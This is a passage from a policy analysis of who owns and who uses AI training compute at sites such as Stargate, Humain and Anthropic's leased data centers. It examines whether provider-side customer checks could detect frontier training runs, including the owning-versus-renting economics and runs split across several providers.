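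Apertus is close to the working threshold on either estimate. Training it took between a third and a half as much computation as GPT-4, which finished training three years earlier, and 60 to 100 times less than Astra.

Earlier public efforts were smaller. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on 384 A100s in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. By the same formula, training on 366 billion tokens took about 4 × 10^23 operations, only slightly more than GPT-3 had needed two years before. Mistral thanked the operators of a public supercomputer in its first paper, which suggests that companies also use these machines in their early stages. Other universities and companies have trained models on public machines, but none is known to have produced a frontier model there.

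These are the easy cases for a customer check. Researchers usually must apply to a public center by name and describe their project before they get machine time, and the center records the hours it grants. *Apertus 1.5* reports that its project received 9 million chip-hours and that the logged training runs used about 2 million. That is 22 percent, close to the share of research computing that MiniMax spent on final runs. The Swiss center's staff also worked on the training, so the operator knew far more about the run than Amazon or Oracle would normally know about a tenant's.

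### Stargate UAE

In the Gulf projects, by contrast, the state or a state-linked company supplies the computing and an American company uses it. The largest is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, which its backers plan to expand to 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The company is therefore better described as state-linked than state-owned.

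Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely chip owner and OpenAI as the user. On 23 November 2026 it showed no chips in operation. It projected that the first two buildings would start running on 1 December with 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100e, and that the site would reach 2 million H100e in early 2028.

The December date is weak evidence. Epoch AI's newest satellite image was a year old, and it based the date partly on progress at a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was itself more than a year late. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington said a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). By late October it was still unclear how far the first phase had got, according to The National's *UAE's AI power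 advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. People familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was going as planned. Splitting up the campus would make it less useful for the largest training runs if the sites could not work closely together.

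If the first 253,000 H100e opened as one cluster, they could complete a 90-day run of about 6.5 × 10^26 operations, the same as the estimate for Astra. OpenAI could therefore train a frontier model there, but the public statements mostly describe uses that fit inference better than training. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the cluster will connect every UAE government agency and company to advanced models, and the ambassador spoke of serving half the world's population.

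OpenAI would still be a separate customer at the site, as it is at Abilene, so the arrangement contradicts only the claim that large cloud companies own the chips. How much this matters to a regulator depends on who operates the chips. In 2025 the US Commerce Department said that G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. If Oracle runs the cloud service, the usage records fall under US law and G42 is mainly an investor. If G42 runs it, a company controlled by another country's national security adviser would have the records of OpenAI's work, and Washington could get them only by using G42's need for more chips as leverage.

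Reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to Epoch AI. At 2.5 H100e each, a full year's allowance would only just fill the first 200 megawatts. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites, Reuters reports. The Commerce Department also attached security and reporting requirements to the chip purchases it approved for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025. Export licenses are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell what customer checks those requirements include. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China suggests that the requirements are mainly meant to keep out Chinese users.

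### Humain

Humain is state-owned. Since 1 November 2026, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has held 51 percent of it and Saudi Aramco, the mostly state-owned oil company, has held the other 49 percent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. A second state fund is lending Humain up to $667 million for about 25 megawatts of GPUs and for power lines and substations.

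Humain's existing computing capacity is small and mostly serves users. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain's cloud runs on Nvidia and AMD chips, that its customers include Saudi government bodies and businesses, and that the software company Adobe is moving some data-labeling work there. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Luma AI, a Californian developer of video models, planned to use Saudi machines mainly for inference. Humain had led a $900 million investment in Luma, so here too the provider has a stake in its customer.

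The US government has approved Humain's purchase of 35,000 Blackwell chips, about 87,500 H100e. That would be enough for a 90-day run of 2 × 10^26 operations if they were all in one cluster, but Humain's known orders are smaller. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes about 6,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 15,000 H100e, for the last quarter of 2026. Another 21,000 GPUs from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, should follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements.

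Humain has set aside 50 of the 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin machines, or about 15,000 GPUs, for a US client it has not named. Even if those chips were no faster than Blackwells, they would equal 37,500 H100e, nearly enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. The proponents' checks could identify a customer like this, whose name is not public. Humain needs US export approval for the chips, so American officials could ask who the client is.

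A customer check at another planned Saudi site would reveal less. The neocloud Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts from late 2027 at a campus that Humain is developing with DataVolt, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). DataVolt will own and operate the site, so a check there would identify only another cloud company, as at Sines.

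## Plans and forecasts

Frontier developers will probably still train mostly on other companies' chips in 2029, unless Google and Meta build much faster than OpenAI's partners. OpenAI and Anthropic both talk about having their own data centers, but at every site whose owners are known, another company will own the chips. Anthropic's plan could still weaken customer checks, because Anthropic may end up operating machines that a finance company owns.

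### What an announcement is worth

OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced the $500 billion Stargate programme in January 2025. By around mid-2025 the joint venture had reportedly signed no contracts, according to heise online. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that all seven US sites showed some activity by April 2026, but only 0.6 of more than 9 planned gigawatts were running.

| Site | Plan | State in late 2026 |
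|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 1.2 gigawatts in 2026 | All eight buildings running from 1 November, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Abilene expansion | Growth to 2.1 gigawatts | OpenAI dropped it and Microsoft took the adjacent site |
| Stargate Milam and Lordstown | Up to 1.5 gigawatts together by 2027 | Milam expected at the end of 2028; Lordstown probably 0.3 gigawatts at most, with no date |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | First two buildings complete by late 2026 | One running since April, the other expected in February 2027 |
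| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 5 gigawatts eventually | 1.6 gigawatts of IT power expected in January 2028 |

The dates were fairly accurate for sites where walls were already up, but totals for sites with little or no construction were far too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence that Hyperion's Louisiana site alone will reach 5 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's own forecasts slip too. In June 2026 it expected the first building at Goodnight, a Texas site probably meant for Google, to open that month. By September it had moved the expected opening to December. Epoch says delays are more likely than early openings, and it gives a margin of error of three months either way for the largest sites and six months for others.

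Large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). A campus where land clearing has not yet started is therefore unlikely to matter much before 2029.

### Capacity due by the end of 2028

Globaia's September copy of Epoch AI's data gives the expected size of each site. The table below covers the 13 sites expected to be largest. Its figures include Epoch AI's later revisions and exclude what was already running at the end of November 2026.

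| Site | Chip owner | User | Million H100e still due | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | 5.10 | Dec 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 4.56 | Nov 2028 |
| Stargate Michigan | Oracle | OpenAI | 2.88 | Dec 2028 |
| Stargate Wisconsin | Oracle | OpenAI | 2.63 | Dec 2028 |
| Stargate Milam, Texas | SoftBank | OpenAI | 2.50 | Dec 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | Probably G42 | OpenAI | 2.02 | Jan 2028 |
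| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 0.93 | Mar 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | 4.14 | Jan 2028 |
| Fort Wayne, Indiana | Google | Perhaps Google DeepMind | 2.94 | Jun 2028 |
| Goodnight | Perhaps Google | Perhaps Google DeepMind | 2.28 | Oct 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Perhaps Meta | Perhaps Meta | 2.25 | Nov 2027 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 4.08 | May 2028 |
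| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI and outside developers | 0.35 | Feb 2027 |

The total is 36.7 million H100e, nearly twice what the world's chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The first seven rows have separate owners and users, the next four are in-house, and the last two are mixed.

| Arrangement | Five largest sites, November 2026 | Due by mid-2028 | Due by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
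| One company owns, another uses | 38% | 27% | 56% |
| Only the owner uses | 16% | 53% | 32% |
| Owner and others use | 46% | 20% | 12% |

More than half of this capacity will be rented if it all opens by the end of 2028, even if the owners use all of both mixed sites themselves. The middle column is very different because Epoch AI gives four Stargate sites a single completion date, 31 December 2028. If those sites opened a day late, their 13.1 million H100e would fall outside the period and the rented share would drop from 56 to 32 percent. In practice their buildings will open in stages, so the rented share at mid-2028 should be higher than 27 percent.

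Comparing the five largest sites in each year is fairer. At the end of 2028 these would be New Mexico, Shackelford, Fairwater Wisconsin, Hyperion and Fort Wayne. About 45 percent of their capacity would have a separate owner and user, 33 percent would be in-house and 21 percent mixed. But Michigan is only 2 percent smaller than Fort Wayne, and replacing Fort Wayne with Michigan would raise the share with a separate owner and user to 59 percent.

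The in-house share is also uncertain. Almost two-thirds of it comes from Fort Wayne, Goodnight and Cedar Rapids, where Epoch AI marks the user as speculative. The share may be too high because Google rents out a good part of its chips, or too low because this list omits Google's many smaller sites.

The H100e figures depend on which chips Epoch AI expects in buildings that are still empty. Its July profile, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, gave that site 3.6 million H100e, and the September data gave it 4.6 million, with the same 1,400 megawatts of IT power. Measuring the 13 sites by power avoids this problem and changes the results little. Sites with separate owners and users have 53 percent of the power, in-house sites have 32 percent and mixed sites have 15 percent.

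The forecast depends most on OpenAI's six Stargate sites in the table, which make up 54 percent of all capacity due. Only 5 percent of the remaining capacity clearly has an owner separate from its user. If OpenAI ran short of money or Oracle stopped building, the popular version of the premise would lose most of its support.

### The developers' "own" data centers

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, with the neocloud Fluidstack as its partner. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the resulting projects. About $15.2 billion of it pays for five data centers. The rest buys Google's TPUs through the finance vehicle described earlier.

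Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* calls the Stargate sites OpenAI's "direct builds". The division of ownership looks much the same as Anthropic's:

| Site | Developer of the building | Chip owner | Planned IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | Finance vehicle | 378 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | Finance vehicle | 207 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | Finance vehicle | 168 |
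| River Bend | Hut 8 | Finance vehicle | 245 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | Finance vehicle | 430 |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Abilene | Crusoe | Oracle | 824 |
| Shackelford | Vantage | Oracle | 1,400 |
| New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 1,750 |
| Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 902 |
| Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 988 |
| Milam | SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary | SoftBank | 857 |
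| Lordstown | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 300 |

At Anthropic's sites, the developer sets up a project company that borrows the money and owns the building. Fluidstack leases the building from that company, and Anthropic leases from Fluidstack. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will own a building or the chips at any of the 12 sites.

It is less clear who will operate the chips. Epoch AI says Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for "related deployment and operating services". Fluidstack's software also launches GPU clusters and restarts failed servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This makes it more likely, though not certain, that Fluidstack is a compute provider that could count Anthropic's use.

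Anthropic seems to want more control over its computing. In June 2026 it was planning to lease and manage data centers itself and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over 1 gigawatt, according to a wire story on the radio site 93.5 The Lloyd about The Information's reporting. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic says it expects what it calls Anthropic Direct to be "a growing share" of its computing investment, Forlini reports. If Anthropic ran the machines itself, no outside company would have its usage records.

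The five Fluidstack sites will have 1.43 gigawatts, about as much as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and these sites would be about a quarter of that. Lake Mariner is the furthest along. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100 equivalents at the end of October.

Oracle will probably run the cloud service at its Stargate sites, as it does at Abilene, and would then have the records. SoftBank is an investment company, not a cloud company, and hasn't said who will run the chips at Milam, so a customer check there could depend on an unnamed contractor.

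OpenAI will also have to keep renting elsewhere to meet its capacity target. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts, the Stargate buildings with known opening dates before 2028 would supply about 1.4 of them, including 0.2 in the UAE. Early openings at the other sites would help, but OpenAI would still have to rent most of the capacity from its other suppliers.

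### OpenAI's chips

OpenAI is also designing a chip. In September 2025 Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* noted that OpenAI seemed likely to become a large buyer of Broadcom's custom chips. In October the two companies confirmed that OpenAI would design chips and Broadcom would help develop and deploy them. They plan to install 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, some of it in partners' data centers.

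A chip's designer does not always own it. Google designs and owns chips, but Anthropic will use TPUs that Google designed and a finance vehicle owns. A finance vehicle may also own OpenAI's chips. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe Anthropic's TPU deal as the first on a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts for developers, including OpenAI, through 2028.

Custom chips would also make a threat to cut OpenAI off less credible, because the chips' owner would struggle to find another tenant, as Amazon would with Trainium.

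### What one H100e costs to own or rent

Abilene cost $31.2 billion for 1.019 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, or about $30,600 each including the building. The comparison below covers five years, with the full sum borrowed at 7.75 percent, the rate on Lake Mariner's debt. It assumes that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the site draws 70 percent of its peak power, and that staff and repairs cost 3 percent of the capital cost a year. The rent is $1.34 per H100e-hour, which Epoch AI assumes for long contracts.

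| Cost over five years | Owning | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, building and power equipment | $30,600 | |
| Interest | $7,500 | |
| Electricity | $2,900 | |
| Staff and repairs | $4,600 | |
| Rent, 43,800 hours at $1.34 | | $58,700 |
| Total | $45,600 | $58,700 |

Owning saves about $13,000 if the chip is in use for all five years. If the renter could pay only for the hours it needed, the two would cost the same at:

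45,600 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 34,000 hours, or 78 percent of five years

On these figures, owning the chip is cheaper for a developer that expects to need it for more than about four of the five years. The threshold falls if the building outlasts the chips. About a third of the cost is not for computing equipment, and if that part kept two-thirds of its value, the break-even would be about 66 percent of the five years. The threshold also falls when rents rise, as they did by about 30 percent in early 2026. SpaceX charges Anthropic at least $2.07 for capacity it can leave on 90 days' notice, and at that price owning breaks even at half the hours.

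Long contracts usually make the renter pay even for hours it doesn't need. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the renter owes the full $58,700, so owning is cheaper at any level of use.

Falling prices can make renting cheaper than owning. Epoch AI expects Hyperion, which should open with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, to cost about $14,900 per H100e, half as much as Abilene. If rents also halved after two years, a renter on short contracts would pay $41,100 over the five years, while the owner would still have paid $45,600.

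Under its contract with the neocloud Nscale, Anthropic pays about $45 billion over six years for around 460 megawatts, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). If the 460 megawatts is IT power, the price is about $1.50 per H100e-hour with chips like Abilene's, or about $0.57 with the Rubin chips expected at Shackelford.

### Why developers still rent

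Cost and control both give AI developers reason to own their computers rather than rent them. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's, and that Anthropic Direct should bring "long-term economic advantages". Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes a trend among companies such as Meta to own and control as much of their infrastructure as possible.

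Most developers can't pay up front for the computing power they use. At Abilene's price, the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $53 billion, more than three times its cloud bill for that year. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its $50 billion plan.

The TPU deal shows what lenders charge for that risk. Of the $34.5 billion they committed, Broadcom guarantees the largest part, $24 billion, which pays 5.75 percent interest. Another $4.5 billion has no guarantee, ranks behind the rest for repayment, and pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that financing probably won't limit frontier developers' growth in the near term. That seems right, but it doesn't imply that developers will own more chips, because lenders want a separate company to own the chips and hold them as collateral.

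Renting is also faster when the capacity already exists, and the owner bears the risk of unused or outdated chips. Owners can start renting out their computers, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1, so a developer that trains on its own computers today may have compute customers by 2029.

So Anthropic is the developer most likely to leave ordinary cloud rental, but it will probably do so as a lessee.

### Training in several places at once

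A developer that could split a training run among several sites would have less need for a single large campus. Epoch AI says that linking several campuses into one training cluster is uncommon and that companies have shown it only below frontier scale. Google's account of training Gemini across several data centers suggests the practice is more common, though Google hasn't said how much of the work each site did.

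Linking campuses doesn't necessarily weaken a customer check. Shackelford is 20 kilometers from Abilene, and Oracle owns the chips at both. If OpenAI used both sites as one cluster of 5.6 million H100e, Oracle would have the records for the entire training run. Splitting a run between two providers is harder because they would need a very fast private link between their networks. Linking sites mainly helps companies that own many of them, such as Google and Microsoft.

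Training on many small machines that belong to different people would be a much bigger problem, because no provider would see more than a tiny part of the run. The largest such run appears to be Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet in early 2026 on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is about a twentieth of the working threshold and 1/1,400 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If runs of this kind doubled in size every six months, they would match Astra in 2031, but the frontier will have advanced by then. They could pass 10^25 operations in 2028, which is a reason to worry about a low threshold but not about who trains the leading models.

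### More reinforcement learning and inference

The shift toward reinforcement learning is likely to matter sooner. No frontier developer publishes the share of its computing that it uses for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't measure the trend. The Grok 4 run suggests that the share can be large.

Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, a third of them for pre-training and the rest for generating reinforcement-learning attempts. If it spread the attempts evenly over three other providers, each of the three would see less than 0.7 × 10^25 operations and stay under the threshold. A run ten times larger would put every provider well over it. Splitting the work is therefore much more effective at hiding developers near the threshold than the largest ones.

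The shift also makes it easier to own some capacity and rent the rest. A developer could pre-train on its own cluster and rent whatever machines are available for the attempts. A check on the rented machines would then miss the pre-training.

Demand for inference also keeps the renters growing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach two-fifths after two and a half years, around the middle of 2028. Other companies would own nearly all of the chips, though Anthropic might lease and run a growing part of them itself.
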